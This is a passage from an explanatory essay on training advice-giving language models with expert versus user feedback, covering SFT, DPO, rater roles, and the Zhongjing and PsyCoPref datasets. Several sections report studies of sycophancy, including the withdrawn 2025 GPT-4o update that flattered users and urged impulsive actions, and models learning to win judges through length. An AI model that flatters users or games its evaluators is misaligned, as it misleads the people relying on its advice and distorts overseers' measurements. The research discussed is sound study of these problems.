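DPO did much better on news than SFT and about as well as PPO and GRPO, even though its score dropped by 32 points from Reddit to news. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from that drop that methods like DPO excel in the field they were trained on and transfer badly. For a developer who cares about the new field, however, the score in the last column matters, not the drop. The DPO result is also fragile. They ran DPO with and without an SFT stage first, and the other run won 85% on Reddit and only 38%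 on news.

Better data made more difference than the training method, and good demonstrations from the right field worked better than comparisons from a different field. Llama trained with SFT on a larger model's summaries of the news articles won 83% of comparisons on news. DPO on pairs that set those summaries against the original human ones reached 79%. A tenth of the data worked just as well. The judge was a language model, so it may favor text by other language models, but the gain is too large to dismiss easily.

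The engineering and cooking test resembles advice more closely, and there the methods hardly differed. Most scores lay between 54% and 66% in both fields, including those of the untrained Llama model. One example suggests that these scores may not reflect what a specialist would find helpful. Someone asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey serve to flavour it, and the DPO model, trained on engineers' answers, explained dripping fat, smoke and the risk of an oven fire. The judge counted this sort of reply as helpful, but a cook might not. Similarly, a palliative nurse might not find advice helpful if it came from a model trained on surgeons' answers.

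Preference training also narrowed the range of answers. Karouzos and colleagues had the Llama model write 16 summaries of each text and measured how much they differed in meaning. SFT on Reddit data kept the most variety. On a scale where 0 means that all 16 summaries mean the same, DPO scored 0.23, PPO and GRPO scored about 0.10 higher, and training on the larger model's summaries scored only 0.06 or 0.07. Uniformity does little harm in a news summary, but on the daughter's question, every family with the same dilemma would get the same recommendation, with no sign that competent advisers differ.

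SFT preserves such differences better. If seven experts wrote answers like A and three wrote answers like B, ideal SFT would produce them in about that proportion, whereas preference training tends to amplify the majority. But preference training doesn't always reduce variety. In AdvisorQA, the models repeated their own wording less after PPO or DPO than after SFT alone, although shared wording is a cruder measure than shared meaning.

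### Choosing what experts should do

Curated answers are enough when experts agree on what a good reply contains and the model can learn the pattern from a modest number of examples (Savage and colleagues' infection task needed 300). They are also enough for teaching format, tone and fixed procedures, such as always asking about other medicines before discussing a dose. When the model never produces a good answer by itself, they are the only practical choice.

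Comparisons are worth collecting when the model already writes good answers some of the time and an expert can tell which they are. This is usually true of a strong model facing a judgment call, where many replies are acceptable and the faults lie in emphasis or omissions. The answers should come from a recent version of the model. If the expert mostly sees sets of answers that are all fine or all bad, her time is better used on other work.

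Most developers use SFT first and comparisons second, partly because a model straight from pretraining produces few answers worth comparing. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* criticizes SFT but found that reinforcement learning needed an SFT stage first to stabilize the model's output format. The starting model also determines which answers the model can learn to give in later training. In Karouzos and colleagues' summary task, a model that went from SFT on news straight to DPO on Reddit comparisons had a 57% win rate on news. Adding SFT on Reddit between those two stages raised this to 66%.

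The geriatrician might begin by reading a dozen of the model's replies to the daughter's question. If none includes a question about the father's capacity, she should write some that do. Once the model regularly produces such replies, she can stop writing and start choosing among them.

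## Whose judgment should count: users, the public or experts

The daughter could choose among the model's replies herself. She asked the question and will live with the answer, and her thumbs-up costs the developer nothing, while the geriatrician expects a fee. The argument for paying the geriatrician has three premises:

1. Training should make advice better, which is different from making people like it more.
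2. People who ask for advice are unreliable judges of its quality.
3. Experts are more reliable judges.

If all three hold, experts should supply the training signal. They hold fairly well for the medical and legal parts of the daughter's question, but much less clearly for the moral part.

### Better advice or better-liked advice

Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) argue in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* that most ethical dilemmas have no single best answer, so advice should be measured by how useful it seems to the person facing the dilemma. If they are right, the daughter's approval is about the best measure of quality a developer can get.

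This view has some merit, since only she can say whether a reply was clear or left her feeling less alone. But her approval doesn't reflect the interests of her father, who may have the most to lose. She also gives it before she has seen how the advice turns out, as in the simulated shop, where satisfaction rose while customers' benefit fell.

Approval may not match what people say they want from a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 228 people with a personal problem what support they would want from an AI system or from someone close to them. People wanted emotional support and reassurance about their strengths far more from someone close, but valued practical information about equally from either. Another 391 people discussed a problem with a chatbot that either took their side or stayed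 neutral. They rated the one that took their side higher on emotional support and reassurance, but no higher on information.

### What users reward

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when it shouldn't. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

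The model did well in tests before launch, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company went with the users' response. These testers specialised in how the model should behave, not in medicine or counselling, so the episode is better evidence against relying on approval than for hiring outside experts. Because several changes went in at once, nobody can say how much the clicks contributed.

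Controlled experiments separate the causes better. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

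Ordinary models behave much like the agreeable chatbot. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 of them Reddit posts by people who, according to the forum's users, had behaved badly. In 51% of cases, the models told the poster that he or she was not at fault. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants and find that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

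How much damage this does is less certain. In an additional study by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Their three-week study did find that users of a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with real-life social contact than users of a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The evidence that people prefer sycophantic chatbots is clearer. After 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

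*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model. It tested how often GPT-5.4-mini stuck to true answers when a user pushed back. The model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree at almost any cost. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of these versions or got its feedback on their emails. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions above the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable. The quality of their finished emails was about the same whichever version they used.

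### Is approval really to blame?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) raise the best objection to this account in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade how far answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. They then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more, and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the one that agreed less. A positive gap means that raters leaned towards agreement.

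| Who made the comparisons | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Crowdworkers who imagined they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Annotators from five countries, in a project on diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserved agreement. But when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the site's users strongly favoured the answer that sided with the user, while the other two groups hardly did. The datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so this contrast may not be due only to who was judging. Still, it suggests that much of the problem comes from having a stake in the answer. A stranger with no medical training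 might therefore judge the daughter's replies more soberly than she does.

Training can also amplify a weak preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a reward model can learn from biased comparisons that agreement is good, and how training then exaggerates the bias. The crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, or odds of about 1.4 to 1. Under the earlier formula, ideal training with $\beta = 0.1$ would make the more agreeable answer about 35 times as likely as the other, if the two were equally likely at the start and differed only in how agreeable they were. Real answers differ in many other ways, so this is an extreme case.

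Sycophancy may also enter before anyone compares answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On a benchmark of personal advice and social judgment, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% for sycophancy after pretraining, 74.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 73.7% after preference training. Across three benchmarks, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

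Unlike GPT-4o, these models did not learn from live users' clicks, so this doesn't rule out user approval as a cause of sycophancy. But it does mean that a developer can't get rid of sycophancy just by replacing users with experts at the comparison stage. If the curated answers flatter people, the model will have learned to flatter before the geriatrician compares any answers.

Sycophancy is a reason to use disinterested raters, but they need not be experts. Experts are useful because laypeople, even disinterested ones, miss factual errors. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay participants rated AI answers of low medical accuracy about as highly as doctors' answers. A lay rater might notice that answer A flatters the daughter but miss that it misstates the law on capacity.

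### Do experts prefer different advice?

Terwiesch and Meincke directly compared lay and expert judgments of ethical advice. They took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions. All 20 were published after GPT-4's training, and GPT-4 answered them in Appiah's style and at about the same length. Raters saw both answers without their sources and chose the one that would be more useful to the reader. Online participants chose GPT-4's answer 311 times out of 517, or 60%. Wharton MBA students split almost evenly, 135 to 128. Academics and clergy with expertise in ethical decisions chose GPT-4's answer 61 times and Appiah's 49 times, which was not a significant preference.

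The experts chose GPT-4 55% of the time, only five points less often than the online participants. The journal version, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), reports that just 11 experts made these choices, too few to detect a moderate preference. The confidence interval is compatible with experts choosing GPT-4 anywhere from about a third to three-quarters of the time, so the results don't show that experts saw through advice that had impressed the public.

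Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, ran a larger comparison using GPT-4o, without an expert panel. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which may explain part of its advantage. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of Appiah's columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

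Both models are now several generations old. Meincke and colleagues ran a new experiment with 642 people but used GPT-4 again, so they tested the finding on more raters, not on a better model. Participants preferred GPT-4's advice in 53.7% of choices when the sources were hidden and in 46.8% when they were shown. A developer who wants raters to judge the advice should therefore hide who wrote it.

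These studies measure how people rate advice, and critics doubt that such ratings reveal its quality. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a crowd worker reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah has thought about at length. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to another study of GPT-4, attributes such results to style. Both objections are reasonable, but Marcus assumes that Appiah judges better than the crowd, which a comparison of preferences can't establish. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, found the same weakness more widely, since tests mostly check whether a model matches human judgments on selected scenarios. The results of such tests depend largely on which people are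 chosen to judge.

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and therapists rated language models' answers above those of licensed therapists, finding them clearer, more encouraging and more respectful. The therapists were still reluctant to recommend the models for anything beyond general information. If therapists and users agree about warmth and clarity, there's little reason to pay therapists to rate either. It's better to have them judge what users can't, such as whether an answer missed a warning sign.

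### Three roles for a rater

So far, "better judge" has meant someone who is more likely to be right. Coyne argues that raters can have three roles, and being right matters in only one of them. Under *extension*, raters decide as the designers would. Under *evidence*, they supply independent information about the facts or about what a community believes. Under *authority*, they have a right to settle the question because they represent the public, whether or not there is a correct answer.

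The choice affects every step of data collection. The sample questions in this table adapt Coyne's account to the daughter's case.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who tend to agree with the designers | "Which reply best fits our policy on family disputes?" | Against the designers' own answers, or by agreement among raters | One winner; treat dissent as noise |
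| Evidence about facts | People with expertise in the subject | "Given what you know about dementia, is this reply accurate?" | By agreement among raters | Usually one winner |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people here find this reply disrespectful to the father?" | Not by agreement, because the range of views is what the designers want to learn | Keep the percentages |
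| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | "Should the system be able to urge a move against his wishes?" | Neither by agreement nor against the designers' answers | By a fair rule, often majority vote |

InstructGPT's contractors mostly served as an extension of OpenAI's judgment, and the company tested applicants partly on how well they agreed with its researchers. The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update were also applying OpenAI's standards.

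Coyne describes several mistakes a developer can make when using expert judgment. It defeats its own purpose if it recruits geriatricians for their knowledge and then drops those who disagree with its staff. If it tells raters only that a reply should be "helpful", one may apply company policy, another clinical standards and a third personal taste, and their labels will not measure any one thing. A developer can also mislead the public by advertising that doctors guide its model while quietly overruling them, which seems to move responsibility to the doctors while the company keeps control.

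Coyne chooses between the roles by looking at what would make a label correct. A dose's toxicity doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so the developer needs evidence from people who know about it. If the label is about whether a phrase is offensive, the developer needs evidence about the community whose standards determine the answer. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne recommends extension or authority and rules out evidence. If the choice between the father's autonomy and his safety is such a case, an ethicist's vote should count no more than anyone else's.

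### Are there moral experts?

Ethicists can supply evidence only if they know something that other people don't. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather the facts and think, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who doesn't. He thought that thinking carefully about ethics for a living should help, as it does in other fields, but did not claim that ethicists have special insight.

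Ethicists disagree, and not only about hard cases, which makes it difficult to train a model on their judgments. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgments. For each case, such as a patient who refuses treatment, the ethicist rated how strongly each possible response bore on four duties, including respecting autonomy and avoiding harm, and then said which response was right. The program searched for a rule that explained all of these judgments. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted one ethicist's judgments. A modern reward model can learn from conflicting labels, but the single score it gives each response still can't satisfy both sides.

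Disagreement alone doesn't refute expertise, since doctors disagree too. But in medicine, people can often find out later who was right. Michael Cholbi argued in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007) that ethics lacks such a test. People who need moral advice don't know enough to tell which advisers give it well, so even if moral experts exist, others can't reliably identify them. A developer recruiting ethicists has the same problem. It can check for a doctorate, which shows that someone has studied moral arguments, but it is disputed whether such study leads to better advice.

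Schwitzgebel, who also worked on the Dennett model, and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran the best-known experiments on the question. They tested whether philosophers' verdicts depend on the order in which they read the cases. In one familiar pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one case, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Anyone with a settled view of the two cases should give the same answers whichever comes first.

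In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which moral cases were presented affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other academics and people outside universities. The order also changed which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) tested whether reflection or expertise reduced these effects. Asking participants to wait and think about other versions of the case did not reduce them. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issue, or a stable prior opinion about it, were no less affected.

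These results apply quite directly to preference data, because raters comparing two answers also read them in some order and judge them quickly. A developer can randomise the order so that the bias doesn't systematically favour either answer, but this won't reveal a settled judgment if the rater never had one.

Defenders of moral expertise can reply that other experts are also sensitive to wording. Barbara McNeil and colleagues showed in 1982 that physicians' choices between surgery and radiation depended on whether they read survival rates or death rates. Those physicians still knew about cancer, so experts can have real knowledge and give unstable verdicts. The comparison is limited, however, because physicians can also point to a record of outcomes as evidence of their expertise.

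A more promising reply is that expertise lies in spotting what matters in a case rather than in reaching the verdict. An ethicist reading the daughter's question might notice that her father can be capable of one decision and not another, that his wishes from before the diagnosis deserve weight, that her own exhaustion counts, and that a trial at home is easier to undo than a sale of the house. Two ethicists could agree on all of this and still recommend different things. The philosopher Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that understanding why something is right matters more than holding a correct belief about it on someone else's word. By that standard, a good answer gives the daughter reasons she can weigh for herself, and an ethicist should be well placed to judge whether it does.

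This reply also has problems. Deciding that something is relevant is already a moral judgment. For example, a strict utilitarian, who judges acts only by their effects on well-being, gives a past promise no weight of its own. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments measured verdicts and principles, so they don't test whether philosophers are better at noticing considerations. *Limitations of Computational Morality*, a paper on whether AI could improve people morally, notes that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible, which still needs examination.

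Even so, the narrower claim is easier to accept because other people can check it. Once an ethicist points out that the father may be able to make this decision, the daughter, her brother and the geriatrician can all see that it matters. They do not have to take the ethicist's word for it, so Cholbi's problem is much less serious. Developers should therefore ask ethicists what a reply leaves out, because a preference for answer A does not record this. One way to do so is to have philosophers write scoring criteria.

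### Dividing up the daughter's question

Coyne's main proposal is that developers split quality into separate dimensions and collect labels for each from suitable raters, with separate instructions and checks, instead of asking any one group whether an answer is good overall. For the daughter's question, the division might look like this.

| Part of the answer | Raters | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Is it right about dementia, capacity and the law? | Geriatricians and lawyers | Evidence about facts |
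| Does it miss anything that matters morally? | Ethicists and experienced social workers | Evidence, if the narrower view of moral expertise is right |
| Would people from the family's community find it disrespectful? | A sample of that community | Evidence about a community's views |
| Is it clear, and can she act on it? | People who have cared for a parent | Evidence about users' needs |
| Should it sound warm or neutral? | Staff or contractors following the company's guidelines | Extension |
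| May it recommend overriding his wish, or should it leave the choice to her? | A representative sample of the public | Authority |

Under this division of labour, users still give feedback, but only on things they can judge. A thumbs-up from the daughter could mean that the reply was clear or that it flattered her. A carer who has no stake in her family and answers a specific question about clarity is less likely to mistake flattery for clarity.

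Researchers already collect separate ratings for different qualities of a reply. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a study of everyday advice on well-being, expert raters scored each reply on six statements and then ranked the replies overall, because separate scores don't show how raters trade one quality off against another. They also named one thing they would add or change. Coyne would go further and have different people rate different qualities, which costs more because each quality needs its own raters and instructions.

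Someone still has to combine the separate scores. Suppose that answer A scores 6 out of 10 for accuracy and 8 for giving the daughter something she can act on, while the cautious answer C scores 9 and 3. With equal weights, A wins by 14 to 12. If accuracy counts double, C wins by 21 to 20. Coyne acknowledges this problem and points out that ordinary preference training has it too, since a rater who marks A as better has already weighed accuracy against usefulness without saying how. The developer therefore also has to decide whose judgment sets the weights. A geriatrician can give evidence about how dangerous a particular error would be, but how much risk a chatbot should accept in order to give the daughter a usable answer isn't a medical question. A developer that simply picks the weights has answered that question itself.

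## What experts are asked to produce

A developer has to decide which experts to ask and what to ask them for. In an hour, the geriatrician could compare about 30 pairs of replies, write two replies, or draft a rule for a model to apply to replies she will never read.

### Five forms of feedback

The table shows what she might produce for the daughter's question. The costs assume she charges $150 an hour. The times for comparing and scoring are consistent with the studies below, and the other times are guesses.

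| Form | Her output | What it tells the model | What it leaves out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ranking | A, then C, then B | Which of these replies to favour | Her reasons, and whether A is good enough | 2 minutes a pair, $5 |
| Separate scores | A: accuracy 3 of 5, clarity 5. C: accuracy 5, clarity 2 | Where each reply is strong or weak | How much each quality matters | 2 to 4 minutes a pair, $5 to $10 |
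| Ideal answer | A new reply that begins with the father's capacity to decide | One good reply, word for word | What is wrong with A, B and C | 30 minutes, $75 |
| Correction or critique | In B, "arrange the move now" becomes "ask his doctor whether he can weigh this risk" | Where the reply went wrong | Whether a different approach would be better | 5 to 10 minutes, $13 to $25 |
| General principle | "Before advising someone to override a relative's wish, ask whether the relative understands the risk" | A rule for many questions | What to do when rules conflict | Hours or days once, then very little per reply |

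Rankings are easy to collect, and standard training methods can use them directly. Lambert says that developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings, such as a score from 1 to 5 for a single reply, as extra information. But the geriatrician would give the same ranking whether she thought A was excellent or barely acceptable. If the response scale has an even number of options, she also can't record a tie, so having to choose between replies that seem equally good to her adds noise.

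Separate scores need not take much longer. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared answers to clinical questions in their own specialties. The answers came from three general-purpose models and OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinicians. The physicians judged each pair on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Judging all five took a median of 127 seconds, about as long as the lawyers in JudgmentBench took to make one overall choice.

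The separate judgments showed differences that an overall preference would hide. The physicians found Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about equally accurate. But on clinical utility, Claude's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 13.7 percentage points, while Gemini won slightly more comparisons than it lost.

However, asking separate questions doesn't guarantee separate judgments. Every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer. Length does not itself make an answer more accurate, though a longer answer may contain more correct facts. Physicians who spend two minutes reading two answers and answering five questions about them may partly be recording one general impression five times.

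Ideal answers can teach the model something it would never write by itself, but doctors aren't necessarily good at writing them. In *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe doctors' online replies as accurate and good at drawing out symptoms, but also short, informal and sometimes incoherent because doctors are busy. They therefore trained their model on a mixture of doctors' replies and longer, tidier ones from ChatGPT.

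Even doctors with plenty of time may now write worse answers than the model they are supposed to teach. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test OpenAI published in April 2026. GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored 59.0. OpenAI designed both the test and the product, and such tests may reward thoroughness more than a patient would. Still, a developer who trains a strong model to copy typical doctors' replies could make it worse.

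A correction uses the expert's knowledge without asking her to write a whole answer. It also makes an unusually precise preference pair, with the edited reply as the winner and the original as the loser. Suppose the geriatrician changes one sentence in the middle of answer B. Both versions share the prompt and every word before the edit, so the model gives those words the same probability in each, and they cancel out of the DPO loss. Training then acts only on the text from the edit onward. Corrections are useful only while experts can still improve on the model, and that is getting harder. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors in OpenAI's original HealthBench tests could improve answers by models from September 2024, but the newer GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors' own responses.

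A critique is a comment such as "B never asks whether he understands the risk." It gives the reason for the expert's judgment, which a ranking leaves out, but standard training losses cannot use it directly. A person or another model must first turn it into a score, a rewritten reply or a rule.

A principle is a rule that covers many cases, whereas a rubric lists criteria for one question. The expert writes a principle once, and a language model then uses it to score or compare any number of replies. This takes the expert little work per reply but gives her less control over the judgments. For example, the model may treat "understands the risk" as "has been told about the risk", and the geriatrician who wrote the principle will not notice unless she checks some of the model's judgments.

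### What good data needs

The prompts should resemble what people really ask, but a random sample of real conversations contains too few of the dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. A random sample of 10,000 messages would therefore contain about one of the first kind and five of the second, so developers have to seek out such cases. About a third of the examples in HealthBench Professional came from doctors who were trying to make models fail.

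Ambiguous cases matter as well as obvious ones. Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of leading models. In its August 2026 results, newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones but still sometimes handled creative writing and role-play about suicide poorly. Prompts in which everyone in danger says so plainly would not reveal this weakness.

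The two answers in a pair should be close in quality, but not so close that the choice is arbitrary. The reward model learns little from easy pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient that pushes the two scores apart has size $1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the current scores of the winner and the loser. This is 0.5 when the scores are equal but 0.018 when the winner is already 4 points ahead, so the two minutes an expert spends on such a pair barely change the model.

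Very close pairs have the opposite problem, because the expert can barely tell which answer is better. If she picks the better answer 55% of the time, her choice carries about 0.007 bits of information, when settling which is better takes one bit. If she picked it 75% of the time, her choice would carry 0.19 bits, about 26 times as much. For the daughter's question, a useful pair might be two replies that both respect the father's wishes, where only one asks whether he understands the risk.

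Raters also need the context that makes an answer good or bad. If the daughter mentioned three messages earlier that her father had twice left the gas on, answer A looks much worse. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) similarly notes that an ordinary request can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. But longer conversations are harder to label. Lambert explains that when raters judge every turn, the conversation usually continues from the reply they chose, so early choices determine which later replies anyone sees.

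Before raters work alone, they should hold calibration sessions, in which they judge the same replies, compare their results and clarify the instructions. Lambert describes the first weeks of a data contract as largely calibration. In a session on the daughter's question, raters might find that one geriatrician treats a missing referral as a safety error and another treats it as a matter of style. The instructions should specify which question the raters are answering and leave the answer to them.

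Raters should record the reasons for their preferences, at least briefly. When two experts disagree, those reasons help others find out whether one of them simply missed a sentence.

Finally, raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. Feng and colleagues hid the names, displayed all answers in the same format and put them in random order. Most physicians saw no citations, because a system's choice of sources can reveal which system wrote an answer. Even so, physicians with OpenEvidence accounts favoured its answers more strongly than other physicians did. They may have recognised its style or become used to it, and hiding names doesn't prevent either.

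### Zhongjing

*Zhongjing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to take a medical model through the whole sequence of training with expert feedback. Zhongjing was a Chinese model with 13 billion parameters and is now only of historical interest. The team continued its pretraining on medical texts, fine-tuned it on material that included about 70,000 conversations between doctors and patients, and then used RLHF.

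For each question, the model wrote four answers, which medical postgraduates and physicians ranked independently. If two annotators disagreed on the order, a third expert decided. Four answers can be ordered in 24 ways, so the third expert probably had to decide often. The final data contained one order per question and no record of disagreements.

The annotators followed nine criteria, ranked by importance. Accuracy came first, then safety and ethics, which included respect for the patient's choices. Clarity came fifth and a warm tone last. When two criteria conflicted, the annotators followed the higher-ranked one.

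This order protects against charming but dangerous answers, though it can also give odd results. If answer A contains a trivial error about the law and answer C contains none, the rule, applied strictly, ranks C first, even though C gives the daughter almost nothing to act on.

The experts also wrote corrections. When all four answers contained errors, they replaced them with a reply such as "I'm sorry, I don't know." This did not supply the right answer, but it taught the model to admit ignorance, whereas a ranking would only have taught it to prefer the least wrong answer.

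Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on the 20,000 ranked items, then used it to train Zhongjing with PPO. Compared with a version without RLHF, the finished model improved most in safety and reply length, and only slightly in professionalism and fluency. The safety result is more convincing than the others because people with medical training judged it, while GPT-4 judged the other qualities. The longer replies could mean that the model had become more informative, or that it had learned that annotators like long answers. The instructions encouraged that preference by describing overly brief language as unacceptable.

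HuatuoGPT, from the same year, used language models instead of doctors to score answers for its reward model. Zhongjing did better than HuatuoGPT in Yang and colleagues' tests, but the two models differed in too many other ways to attribute the result to the doctors' rankings. Later projects have mostly kept the cheaper approach of scoring with a language model, and used experts to set the standards it applies.

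### PsyCoPref

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built such a dataset for counselling, called PsyCoPref. Experts in social work and psychiatry helped write seven principles. A good reply should:

- show empathy
- fit the client's situation
- be clear and concise
- avoid harmful content
- help the client explore his or her own thoughts
- support the client's autonomy and confidence
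- suit the client's readiness to change

The team collected 26,483 messages from people seeking help. For each message, four models drawn from a pool of 20 wrote replies. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each of the seven principles, and the reply with the higher average in each pair counted as better. The team dropped pairs whose averages differed by less than 1 point, which left 34,329 pairs for training and 2,324 for testing.

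Averaging gives all seven principles equal weight. Suppose one reply scores 2 for avoiding harm and 5 on the other six principles (an average of 4.57), while a second scores 5 for avoiding harm and 3 on the others (an average of 3.29). PsyCoPref would rank the first reply higher even though it is more harmful, while Zhongjing's rule would rank the second higher. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights should ideally depend on the case.

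The principles also focus on the client, so if the daughter is the client, "autonomy" means hers. None of the seven principles directly protects her father, so a warm reply that helped her feel confident about moving him against his will could score very well. Experts who write principles for one setting, here a client talking about their own life, may not foresee that a model will apply them in others.

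Two therapists checked 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 174. One agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 184 and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. This is encouraging, but the difficult pairs had been dropped, and success on pairs at least a point apart is little evidence that GPT-4o can choose between two similar replies.

The check was cheap. Each therapist received $1,500, or about $60 an hour, which implies 25 hours of work. In that time, each judged these 200 pairs and another 200 described below, and scored some single replies. Each comparison, including the separate judgments on the principles, therefore took less than four minutes and cost less than $4. At $3.75 a pair, having one therapist label the whole training set would have cost about $129,000.

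Zhang and colleagues used the data to train Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using either ordinary DPO or an iterative version. In each round of the latter, the model wrote eight new replies to each message, a reward model trained on PsyCoPref picked the best and worst, and DPO used them as a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's replies with GPT-4o's own. The table shows how often it preferred the Llama model's replies.

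| Training | No length limit | Length similar to GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Llama 3 | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| Iterative DPO | 87.0% | 77.0% |

With the length limit, the best result falls by ten points, and the model trained with ordinary DPO wins slightly less than half the time. So the model had learned, in part, to write more. The 77.0% is the fairer figure, but it has a more serious problem.

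GPT-4o produced the labels used to train the reward model, which was then used to train the Llama model. GPT-4o also judged the result by the same seven principles. If GPT-4o overvalues some habit, such as naming the client's feelings at length, training will strengthen that habit and the win rate will rise even if no client is better off. The reward models matched GPT-4o's labels about 98% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the therapists, which suggests that the models learned GPT-4o's preferences in places where the therapists' judgment differed.

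Human judgments partly address this circularity. The two therapists compared another 200 pairs of replies by the trained model and GPT-4o, in shuffled order, and their judgments matched GPT-4o's 82.5% of the time. They preferred the trained model by a clear margin both with and without the length limit, though they found its replies less clear without the limit. The improvement therefore seems real, but this human evidence comes from two people applying the same principles.

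One of the published examples shows what those principles can miss. A client describes months of fear about being killed by relatives and about strangers poisoning food and water. The winning reply offers detailed sympathy, asks about other symptoms and suggests ways to manage the fear. It beats a more general reply from GPT-4o, but neither suggests a psychiatric assessment. The models were playing a therapist in a continuing session, so a referral might have come later, but a clinician free to rank the replies by any standard might still have rejected both. Zhang and colleagues say that therapists should review the model's replies before clients see them.

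### OpenAI's clinicians

OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that more than 170 of them had helped to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. They contributed in one or more of four ways:

- writing ideal responses to mental health prompts
- analysing model responses from a clinical point of view
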